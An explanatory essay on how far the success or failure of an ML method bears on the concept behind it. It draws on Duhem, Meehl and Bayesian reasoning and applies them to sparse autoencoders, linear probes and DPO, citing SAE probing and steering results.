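# Mistaking the fate of a method for the fate of the concept behind it

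## Concepts, methods and the assumptions that connect them

Machine learning researchers often test an idea indirectly, by building a technique that relies on it and seeing how well the technique performs. They may then drop the idea if the technique does badly, or take it as confirmed if the technique does well. Both inferences are usually weaker than they look, because the technique's performance also depends on the data, the settings, the training procedure, and how researchers chose to turn a general claim into something a computer can calculate.

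In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than linear probes, a much simpler tool, at detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks a language model's internal state into a few active pieces from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each piece will match something recognizable, such as "this text is in French". A linear probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict one property from the same internal state. Much of the interest in SAEs came from the belief that language models store a great many properties at once, as overlapping directions. The team left open whether the result was evidence about SAEs or about how models store information. The model may have had no single feature for harmful intent, or it may have had one that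 the SAE failed to learn. In either case, the team counted the result against SAEs as a practical tool.

A *concept* is the claim or objective behind a method, such as "models store features as directions". A *method* is a specific procedure that applies or tests the concept, including its loss function (the quantity that training reduces), data and settings. *Operationalization* means turning the concept into something that can be computed or measured. An *auxiliary assumption* is anything besides the concept that must hold for the method to work.

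The logic fits on one line. A hypothesis H rarely yields a prediction P by itself; it does so together with auxiliary assumptions A1 to An:

H and A1 and A2 and … and An → P

If P is false, at least one item on the left is false, but it need not be H. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of water that seems to boil at 120°C at sea level, where either thermodynamics or the thermometer may be wrong. The paper concerns a nurse whom a Dutch court sentenced to life imprisonment in 2003, after a statistician put the probability that chance alone had placed her at so many medical emergencies below 1 in 342 million. A court acquitted her in 2010. The calculation assumed, among other things, that emergencies were as likely by day as by night, which is questionable because more patients die at night. The low probability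 was therefore evidence against chance and that assumption taken together, not against chance alone.

If P comes true, H does not follow either, since a quite different hypothesis may also imply P. How much a result should change anyone's confidence in a concept depends on how probable the result would be if the concept were true and how probable it would be if the concept were false.

### Activations, features and directions

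When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. That list is an *activation*, and one can treat it as a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". The linear representation hypothesis gives each feature a direction in the space and makes the activation a sum:

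x = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + … + zm·am

Here x is the activation, m is the number of features, a1 is the direction of the first feature, and z1 measures how strongly that feature is present. For real networks the hypothesis requires only an approximate fit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) put the idea in this form in *Toy Models of Superposition* and stressed how little of the network it covers. Only the map from feature values to the activation has to be a weighted sum. The computation that produces those values, such as working out from raw text whether it is French, can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

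Take a layer with two numbers and two features. Let French have the direction (0.6, 0.8) and dog the direction (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to it. A text that is fully French (z = 1) and mentions a dog in passing (z = 0.5) gives

x = 1·(0.6, 0.8) + 0.5·(−0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, 1.1)

Neither 0.2 nor 1.1 represents "French" or "dog". But multiplying x entry by entry with the French direction and adding the products gives the French value, 0.2·0.6 + 1.1·0.8 = 1. The same calculation with the dog direction gives 0.5. A feature is *linearly accessible* when a single weighted sum like this gives its value.

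A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so if a third feature is added, some of the three directions must overlap. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions, along overlapping directions, is called *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the case of three directions 120 degrees apart. If only French is present, at strength 1, the three weighted sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing the negative numbers with zero gives exactly the right answer. If French and dog are both present at strength 1, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so French and dog each read at half their true value. If all three features are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of the features.

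The scheme therefore helps only when few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues saw this in small networks that they trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, along directions that were not all perpendicular.

The three-feature example satisfies the formula for linear representation exactly, by construction. But no single weighted sum reads the French value correctly for all values of the other two features. Its weights would have to give zero on both the dog direction and the third direction, and in a plane only the weights (0, 0) do that. Someone who saw a linear readout fail and concluded that the representation was not linear would therefore be wrong.

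The route from the formula to a working SAE is longer than it looks. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) traces the design to two hypotheses, linear representation and superposition. And indeed the half of an SAE that rebuilds the activation is the formula above, with learned directions and more of them than dimensions. But the formula leaves a lot open:

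- how many directions the dictionary should have
- how heavily to penalize an explanation that uses many of them at once
- which texts to train on
- whether one quick pass through an encoder can work out the z values

Researchers also hope that the dictionary that reconstructs activations most sparsely is the one the model uses, rather than another that fits about as well. Each of these adds an auxiliary assumption that could be false even if the formula is true.

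A concept must still be specific enough to test. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* states the linear hypothesis as the claim that activations can be represented as linear combinations of vectors. Read literally, this is true of any list of numbers, so no experiment could count against it. The claim becomes testable when someone specifies which features, how many, and how close the fit must be. Elhage and colleagues write that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. They offer three working definitions of "feature" and lean towards one of them.

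### Three kinds of concept

The evidence that would refute a concept depends on the kind of concept it is. Superposition and linear representation are claims about what networks are like. They can be true of a given network, false of it, or true of only some of its features, and evidence can count for or against them whether or not any particular tool is useful.

KL-regularized preference learning is a choice of objective. Developers use it to fit a language model to people's judgments about which of two answers is better. They take those judgments as evidence of a reward, a score for each answer, and look for the policy (the model, seen as a distribution over answers) that maximizes

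average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is a fixed model, usually the one training started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one method for optimizing this objective. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

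An objective is suitable or unsuitable rather than true or false, so "refuting" it means showing that a policy that maximized it perfectly would still not be what its designers wanted. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer 1% of the time and a bad one 99% of the time, the good answer's reward is higher by 1, and the penalty's weight, β, is 1. The exact optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales, which raises the good answer's probability to about 2.7%. A better algorithm would not help, because this is already the optimum, so the problem is in the objective. Even so, the problem may be the penalty's weight rather than the use of a penalty, as it is here, since with β at 0.1 the optimum gives the good answer 99.6% of the time. If a DPO run ended up far from the optimum, that would be a finding about DPO or the data it learned from rather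 than about the objective.

Another kind of claim explains why a method works, such as "SAEs produce readable dictionary entries because they recover the features that the network uses". A method can succeed for years while its explanation is false, because some other part of the procedure may be producing the success. Testing the explanation means removing or varying the supposed cause and checking whether the success goes away, since more successes of the same kind add little evidence for it.

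### Where the distinction comes from

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist can never test one hypothesis alone, only a whole group. His best-known example is Newton's theory that light is a stream of tiny projectiles. Combined with Newton's assumptions about how matter attracts and repels these projectiles, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speed of light and found that it is slower in water. Duhem concluded that Foucault had refuted Newton's system as a whole, and that the projectile hypothesis might have survived in some other system if physicists had cared enough to build one.

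Duhem also separated experiments that test a theory from experiments that merely apply one. Someone who measures a battery's voltage to light a bulb relies on electrical theory without testing it. Much AI research applies theory in this way. A team that wants the best detector of harmful requests can compare an SAE with a probe and find out which works better while learning little about superposition.

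Duhem compared a physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor, who must diagnose from the symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels and inspect them one at a time. AI researchers are somewhat better off than Duhem's physicist because they can build a small network whose features they chose themselves and check whether an SAE finds them, which is close to what the watchmaker does.

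The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, went much further. He held that evidence tests science as a whole, and that anyone can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere. Taken as advice, this would protect every concept from every failure. Larry Laudan, whose reply the editors of a reprint of Duhem's chapter summarize, held that such theses are either true and harmless or dramatic and false. Being able to rescue a statement does not make it reasonable to do so. Duhem's narrower point survives this objection, and Meester and colleagues explain that a failed prediction does begin to count against the hypothesis once there is independent evidence for the auxiliary assumptions.

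In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman equated concepts with methods, declaring that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). On his view, laying down a metre stick and timing a beam of light to the moon are different operations, so strictly speaking they involve two concepts of length. Physicists may use one word for both for convenience, provided the results agree wherever both methods apply. By this standard, "feature" would mean "whatever this SAE finds", and an SAE with a bigger dictionary would define a new concept of a feature.

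By the middle of the century most philosophers had turned against the doctrine, and their reasons apply here too. Donald Gillies objected that if a measurement defines the concept, it is automatically valid, and nobody can ask whether it is any good. Carl Hempel complained that science would splinter into endless separate concepts of length and temperature. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his slogan went too far when taken out of context. Psychologists kept a modest version, in which a researcher says which measurement stands in for the concept, treats the choice as provisional, and looks for other measurements that converge on the same thing.

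Psychologists also worked out what to do with a bad result. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) used "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that a test is supposed to reflect but that no single observation defines. Suppose test scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and the correlation fits both. To choose between them, a researcher needs predictions on which the two interpretations differ. If the scores are unrelated to social class or career aims, ambition looks much less likely.

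Cronbach and Meehl wrote that when a prediction fails, "any link in the chain may be wrong", and they listed three possible faults. Each could explain the DeepMind result. The test may not measure the construct, which here would mean that SAEs don't find the model's features. The theory may be wrong, either about superposition or in expecting harmful intent to be built from a few simple features. Or the experiment may have been a poor test, for instance because of its choice of prompts.

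They did not mean that researchers could pick whichever reading is most comfortable. A researcher who revises the theory to account for a bad result has to test the revision on new data, and nobody can maintain a claim despite repeated negative results. They also held users to a different standard from developers. Someone who only wants to use a test should stop relying on it when the evidence is bad, whatever the reason. Smith and colleagues did much the same with SAEs, cutting back their work on the tool without claiming to know which link had failed.

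Three pairs of concept and method from AI research raise the problem in different forms.

| Case | Concept | Method | Observation | Tempting inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Superposition: networks store more features than they have dimensions | Training an SAE and using its dictionary entries | SAE-based probes did worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful requests | Networks do not store features in superposition |
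| Linear probes | Linear representation: an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions | Training a linear classifier to predict a labelled property | The classifier scores poorly | The network lacks the feature, or does not represent it linearly |
| DPO | KL-regularized preference learning: maximize reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy | Training the policy directly on preference pairs | In some comparisons, DPO did worse than reinforcement learning | The objective itself is unsuitable |

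## What a failure or a success can show about a concept

Let C be a concept and A the auxiliary assumptions that a method based on C needs, and suppose an experiment tests whether the method works. The arguments from failure and from success both start from the premise that if C and A are both true, the method works. Each also needs a second premise, which people tend to leave out. Concluding from the method's failure that C is false requires assuming that A is true, which often nobody has checked. Concluding from its success that C is true requires assuming that the method would have failed if C were false.

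Suppose someone thinks a lost ring is buried under a lawn and searches for it with a metal detector. If the detector stays silent, there may be no ring, or the ring may be too deep. If it beeps, it may have found a ring or a bottle cap. The obvious way to check the detector is to see whether it beeps over another ring buried at a likely depth, and then whether it stays silent over a lawn known to have no ring.

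The argument from failure also depends on what "works" means. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) defines a negative result as one where a method does not predict significantly better than existing methods. That definition is sensible for comparing methods, but few concepts imply that a method based on them will beat existing ones. If networks store features as directions, a method built on that idea ought to find some of the directions, but it need not beat a rival that people have been tuning for years. When "works" means "beats the best alternative", the argument's starting premise is often false, and the argument then fails whether or not A is true.

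For an objective such as KL-regularized preference learning, C is the claim that the objective suits its designers' purpose. The two arguments then have the same gaps.

### What the assumptions include

A single letter makes A look like a single thing. The psychologist Paul Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, broke it down into a chain:

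theory and auxiliary theories and "other things equal" and experimental conditions → (if we observe O1, we will observe O2)

Meehl's example is a study of whether introverts and extraverts differ in how much they want company under stress. The experimenter falsely tells some students that they failed an exam, then scores the stories they make up in response to pictures. The right-hand column of the table gives rough equivalents for an experiment on a language model.

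| Link in the chain | Meehl's example | Equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress | The model represents a certain feature |
| Auxiliary theory about the subjects | News of a failed exam makes students anxious | The chosen prompts bring the feature out |
| Auxiliary theory about the instrument | The stories reveal a wish for company | The labels track the feature, rather than something that goes along with it |
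| Other things equal | No group of students reacts in a way that hides the effect | No other property of the prompts hides the feature |
| Conditions | The experimenter did what the report describes | The code does what the paper describes |

This could easily go wrong. A student who usually gets top marks may not believe the news, or may get angry at whoever did the marking, and a weak student may not be bothered by it. Meehl thought that the auxiliary theories in this example were arguably as doubtful as the theory under test, and that the chance of several such theories all being true may be well below the chance that the tested theory is true. Seven independent assumptions that are each 90% likely to be true have only a 48% chance of all being true.

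Meehl adds that hardly any derivation in this kind of psychology is airtight. Researchers get from theory to prediction partly by steps that seem too obvious to write down. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) describe a similar weakness in machine learning in *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*. They find it puzzling that the field has paid so little attention to validity, meaning whether an experiment measures what its designers intend.

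### Where the blame falls

Logic alone isn't enough to identify which link failed, but we can use probabilities to estimate which one most likely did. Suppose a team runs a method and it fails. Beforehand, the team gave C a probability of 0.80 and A, the whole bundle of assumptions, a probability of 0.50. The two are independent, so learning whether one is true wouldn't change the probability of the other. If both are true, the method still fails 10% of the time through bad luck. If C is true and A is false, it fails 90% of the time. If C is false, it fails 95% of the time.

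| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of failure | Probability after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C true, A true | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| C true, A false | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| C false, A true | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| C false, A false | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.16 |

The last column is the product of the two middle columns divided by 0.59, the overall probability of failure. Adding up the rows in which each is true shows that the probability of C has fallen from 0.80 to 0.68 and that of A from 0.50 to 0.23. By far the most likely explanation is that the concept is right and some assumption is wrong.

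Now suppose that the team had checked its assumptions beforehand, so that A was 0.95. If C were true, the method would fail only 14% of the time, instead of 50%. A failure would then lower C to 0.37 but A only to 0.85. So checking the assumptions makes the same failure fairly strong evidence against the concept instead of weak evidence.

The *likelihood ratio* puts this into one number. It is the probability of the result if C is true, divided by its probability if C is false, and it works on odds:

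odds on C afterwards = odds on C before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. With unchecked assumptions, the ratio is 0.50/0.95, or 0.53, which lowers the odds to about 2.1 to 1. With checked assumptions, the ratio is 0.14/0.95, or 0.15, which lowers them to about 0.6 to 1.

Successes follow the same rule. With A back at 0.50, the method succeeds half the time if C is true. If it would succeed only 5% of the time with C false, the ratio is 10, and a success raises C from 0.80 to 0.98. If it would succeed 45% of the time with C false, the ratio is 1.1, and a success raises C only to 0.82, so the team learns very little even though the method worked just as well.

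If a method often succeeds even when C is false, its failure is also weak evidence against C. In the 45% case, the method fails 55% of the time if C is false and 50% of the time if C is true, so a failure lowers the probability of C only from 0.80 to 0.78.

### The moon, and an argument about made-up numbers

In 1979, the philosopher Jon Dorling applied this kind of calculation to a historical episode, which he returned to in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). Observations showed that the moon was gradually speeding up in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the effect from Newton's theory, and astronomers hailed the result as a triumph. Then John Couch Adams found a mathematical oversight in Laplace's work, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Astronomers barely lowered their confidence in Newton's theory and instead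 gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

Dorling argued that this was rational, though it can look like dogmatism. The calculation starts with a prior probability of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the assumption that friction was negligible, and treats the two as independent. If both were true, the observed motion was impossible. If friction mattered, the motion had a probability of 0.05, whether Newton was right or wrong. If friction was negligible and Newton was wrong, the probability was only 0.001, because hardly any rival theory predicted such an effect. The observation lowers the probability of Newton's theory only slightly, to 0.897, and that of the assumption to 0.003.

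Newton's theory keeps most of its probability even if it starts out less probable than the assumption. When Dorling exchanged the two priors, so that the theory began at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory fell only to 0.56, while the assumption fell to 0.07. The theory loses so little because its rivals could not explain the moon's motion either. If they had all predicted the observed motion, the original priors would leave Newton's theory at 0.78 and the assumption at 0.13. Dorling thought that social theories rarely have this advantage. When workers' living standards rose, contrary to Marx's prediction, plenty of other theories could already explain the rise.

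By the same reasoning, a failed prediction can support the theory that made it. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents, and the result differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists still counted the result strongly in the idea's favour, since without such currents they had no reason to expect anything like it. Relativistic quantum mechanics later accounted for the missing factor. A success can also count against a theory. If a subject in a telepathy experiment guessed a thousand cards in a row correctly, Dorling would take it as evidence against telepathy, because its defenders don't expect perfect scores and cheats can produce them.

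The main objection is that the result depends on the probabilities someone chose to put in. Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem that anyone can do in reverse. Swapping all the probabilities that Dorling gave Newton's theory with those he gave the assumption about friction shifts the blame to Newton's theory. Mayo objects that the arithmetic shows how certain beliefs would lead to a verdict, but not that anyone should hold them.

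This is right about the priors but has less force against the other probabilities, which matter more here. Dorling's own check shows that exchanging the priors alone does not reverse the verdict. One would also have to suppose that rival theories explained the moon's motion easily and that friction did not, and astronomers could investigate that. Laplace had investigated one class of rivals, in which gravity takes time to travel, and found that they made the effect far too large unless gravity moved enormously faster than light.

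Mayo also argues that a probability of 0.003 implies positive grounds for thinking the assumption false, whereas astronomers at that stage only lacked grounds for ruling out an error in it. Likewise, in the worked example, A fell from 0.50 to 0.23 without anyone examining any of the assumptions. A team that then wrote "the failure was due to our training data" would be claiming more than it knew.

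Michael Strevens (2001), in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, objected to the standard solution for a different reason: it begs the question against anyone who thinks that the problem has no solution. Strevens's alternative isolates one effect of a failed prediction, which is to rule out that the theory and the assumption are both true. If they are independent, this gives

new probability of C = P(C) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(C) × P(A))

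With 0.80 and 0.50 the result is 0.67, close to the 0.68 of the worked example, and no one has to estimate how well the rivals would have done. The drawback appears in the moon case, where the formula gives Newton's theory 0.78 instead of 0.897.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* (2005) that Strevens's idealization is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. The algebra supports their worry. The formula gives the full effect of a result that C and A together exclude only if that result is exactly as probable when C is true and A is false as when C is false. On Dorling's figures, those probabilities are 0.05 and about 0.02. Strevens answered that they had mischaracterized his proposal. Whoever is right about that, a formula that leaves out the rival hypotheses is unreliable when they predict the result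 poorly.

Some of the assumed numbers in the worked example matter more than others. The assumption that C and A are independent matters little. If they depend on each other as strongly as their priors of 0.80 and 0.50 allow, the failure still leaves C between 0.63 and 0.72. The prior on C has a large effect on its final probability: a sceptic who starts at 0.50 finishes at 0.34, and an enthusiast who starts at 0.95 finishes at 0.91. But both multiply their odds by the same 0.53, so they can agree about the strength of the evidence while disagreeing about the concept. They most need to agree on the probability of A, which accounted for the difference between 0.68 and 0.37.

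Mayo's remedy is to test A. One set of results from the 1919 solar eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction of how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. Arthur Eddington blamed distortion in a mirror, but he was known to believe in Einstein's theory, which made opponents more suspicious. The evidence that counted was an analysis of the data that implicated the mirror, and its merits did not depend on anyone's opinion of Einstein. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010), which works in Karl Popper's tradition, makes the related argument that scientists can measure how well auxiliary hypotheses have stood up to tests of their own and use this in practice.

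### Measuring the probabilities

A *known-answer test* runs the method on a case constructed so that the concept is true, to see whether the method detects it, much as someone might bury a ring to test a metal detector. In machine learning, a researcher can plant a feature in synthetic data or in a small network and count how often the method finds it.

The test guards against blaming the concept for what the method would have missed anyway. The miss rate estimates the probability of failure if C is true. If the method misses 50 of 100 planted features, a failure on a real network is weak evidence against C, lowering its probability from 0.80 to 0.68, as in the worked example. If the method misses only 14, a failure lowers the probability to 0.37. Nobody needs to guess a probability for A, because the miss rate already includes the effect of any assumption that the planted cases test.

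Meehl gives an example of what happens without such a check. A psychologist's theory implies a correlation of at least 0.35, but the study has so few subjects that a true correlation of that size would reach statistical significance only 60% of the time. Even if the theory and every auxiliary are true, up to 40% of such studies will seem to refute it. Meehl compares this to a chemist testing for acids with slips from a jar, knowing that 40% of them give the wrong answer, and writes that people in chemistry would consider this scandalous.

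A known-answer test is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real case. Planted features tend to be cleaner than those a large network learns, so a method's miss rate on them is likely to be lower than its miss rate on real features. If a method can't find planted features, it has a serious weakness, and its failures elsewhere are little evidence about the concept. Even a method that finds them all may fail on a real network because of some difficulty that the test left out, so its failure is strong evidence against the concept only if the planted cases were about as hard as the real one.

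In a *null baseline*, the researcher runs the method where the thing sought is absent or randomized, to see whether it "succeeds" anyway. In the lawn example, this means sweeping a lawn with no ring in it. With a dataset, a researcher might shuffle the labels and keep the model, the amount of tuning and the measure of success the same. The success rate estimates how often the method would seem to work if C were false, which is the rate that differed (5% versus 45%) in the worked example. A null baseline helps researchers avoid crediting the concept with a success that would have happened regardless.

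That rate can be high. In 1966 Meehl and David Lykken cross-tabulated 15 variables, such as father's occupation, birth order and religious preference, from questionnaires completed by 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors. All 105 pairings showed a statistically significant relationship. The relationships were real, with causes too complex to trace. Meehl called these background relationships the crud factor.

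Meehl then imagined psychologists who draw a theory at random from one pot and two variables from another, and pretend that the theory predicts a correlation in a direction they also pick at random. If the average correlation between variables is 0.30 and each group has 37 subjects, they will get a significant result in the "predicted" direction about one time in three, rather than the one time in twenty suggested by the usual significance threshold. For a true theory that succeeds 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a success is then a little under 2. It would be 12 if worthless theories succeeded only one time in twenty.

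Herrmann and colleagues write that most comparisons between machine learning methods appear in papers that introduce a new method, and usually favour it. They cite a neutral comparison of methods for predicting survival times, in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on the choice of datasets, performance measure and way of combining results. We would therefore often expect a new method to come first in the paper introducing it, even if the concept behind it were false.

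More runs won't make a null baseline cover every way a concept can be false. A baseline with shuffled labels covers one way, and there are many others, including some that no one has thought of. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo quotes, called the probability of a result given the falsity of a theory "utterly intractable", because working it out would mean predicting the future of science. Salmon avoided this problem by comparing one theory with another. A researcher can do the same by building a baseline for each rival explanation and claiming only to have done better than those.

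It also helps to predict something more specific than "the method works". Meehl's *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) uses the weather as an example. A theory that predicts rain next April earns little credit when it rains. One that correctly predicts which five days it will rain earns more, and one that also gets the amount right for each day earns a great deal, because getting all that right would be so improbable without the theory. A theory this specific deserves some credit even for a near miss. Suppose a quantity can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and turns out to be 0.4. On Meehl's reckoning, a theory that wrongly predicted a value between 0.1 and 0.3 deserves more attention than one that correctly predicted a value above zero.

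## Sparse autoencoders that disappoint and the superposition hypothesis

The superposition hypothesis is a weaker claim than people's hopes for SAEs might suggest. It requires only that the features' directions overlap and that some procedure can still read the features back. Shi and colleagues include the second condition in their definition, which requires a single decoder, of a type specified in advance, to recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

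The superposition hypothesis doesn't imply that a layer has only one correct list of features, or that people would recognize those features. A network might well represent something that no human language has a word for. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that a training procedure can find the features from activations alone, so a layer could be in superposition even if every SAE trained on it failed.

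### What an SAE adds

An SAE converts an activation x into a list z with one number for each dictionary entry, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary. The function f sets most of the numbers to zero. In the original design it is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss as

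L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(|z1| + |z2| + … + |zm|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Some later designs limit the number of active entries instead. TopK keeps the k largest entries for each activation, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so some activations get more entries than others.

No term in this loss refers to the model's features, because nobody knows what they are. A low loss therefore doesn't mean that the SAE has found them unless the auxiliary assumptions from the first section hold. These include that the dictionary is about the right size and that the encoder can separate overlapping features in one pass. Even a large enough dictionary can go wrong, because SAEs can split one feature into several entries, as Shi and colleagues note. The training texts also have to contain enough examples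 of rare features, and training has to reach the right solution rather than another with a similar loss. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which the result depended heavily on the settings and the random starting point.

The sparsity penalty can make an SAE underestimate a feature's strength even when the dictionary has the right direction for it. Suppose an activation contains one feature at strength 1 and the dictionary has exactly that feature's direction, with length 1. If z is the strength the SAE gives the feature, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the SAE gives the feature a strength of 0.9 instead of 1.

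The penalty can also favour the wrong directions. Suppose the French and dog features are at right angles and nearly always occur together, each at strength 1. Using a separate entry for each gives a penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing midway between them reconstructs the same activation at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the loss is lower with a single entry for "French text about dogs", even if the network handles the two features separately.

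### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a task on which they thought SAEs might have an advantage. They wanted a classifier that recognizes harmful requests, even in kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. An ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of the activation, so it can fit incidental patterns in the training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE entries should be less able to do this if those entries match the model's features.

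The team used layer 20 of the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests and harmless instructions. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are text added to get a model to comply. Some of the harmless instructions looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from training.

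The score was the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The ordinary, or dense, probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single SAE entry could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 could, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

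Two follow-up experiments help locate the fault. The SAEs had learned from ordinary text rather than from the model's own conversations, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data. This closed about half the gap. Because fine-tuning changed only the SAEs, that half can't have been due to how the language model stores information. The team also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. The score fell by no more than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned SAEs. The reconstructions had evidently lost information that the probes needed.

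The comparison was also slightly unfair to the SAEs. While inspecting them, the team found an entry for question marks that separated the two classes very well, because only the harmless data contained questions. They removed this clue and similar ones before training the probes, so the dense probe benefited from a clean-up that the SAEs had made possible.

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few features, such as danger and violence. They list four ways in which the expectation could have failed:

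- Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, is not a simple function of a few features, so even a perfect SAE would not isolate it.
- It is such a function, but the SAE learned the features imprecisely.
- Some of the necessary directions are missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary represents incidental patterns as well as it represents the real signal, so a probe with few entries has no reason to prefer the signal.

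Their guess was a mixture. They also became unsure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

All four explanations are compatible with superposition, and it's hard to see why the result would be less likely in a layer with superposition than in one without it. The dense probe's success doesn't show whether the layer has superposition either, since one direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts whether or not other features overlap with it. The likelihood ratio for superposition is therefore probably close to 1.

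### More probing, and steering

One task might have been an unlucky choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to recognizing basketball players. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE entries whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared it with five standard methods that worked directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

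Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's toolkit would improve results on new data, if the practitioner always used the method that did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Adding SAE probes also didn't help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, SAE probes had no advantage over a standard probe when examples were mislabelled or prompts were altered. Overall, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets.

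SAE probes looked better against a weaker baseline. When they could use every word of a prompt and the baseline could use only the last, they beat the baseline 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the whole prompt. It is also hard to blame the poor results on an outdated design, because eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 showed only a slight improvement over time, which was not statistically significant.

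An SAE entry for "living room" detected the phrase in English sentences with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score dropped to 0.64 because the entry did not respond to the French phrase at all. An entry for an English phrase may still be a good feature of the model, but the test required one that responds to the phrase in both languages.

Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a probe only slightly. If a perfect SAE would often lose this comparison, losing it is weak evidence that an SAE is imperfect and even weaker evidence that superposition is false.

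*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of steering, or altering a model's activations as it writes so that the text takes up a chosen topic. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the topic. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. Steering with SAEs averaged 0.165. Steering with a direction computed by subtracting the average activation without the topic from the average with it scored 0.239. Asking the model to include the topic scored 0.894.

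Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor results to the labels. An SAE entry comes without a name, and a language model usually writes a description of it afterwards. Suppose the description is "baseball" but the entry stands for sports commentary. A fluent, helpful answer in the style of a commentator would score 2 for fluency, 2 for helpfulness and 0 for matching the description, which gives an overall score of zero. In AxBench's separate test of detecting topics, the SAE score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when labelled examples, rather than descriptions, determined which entry to use.

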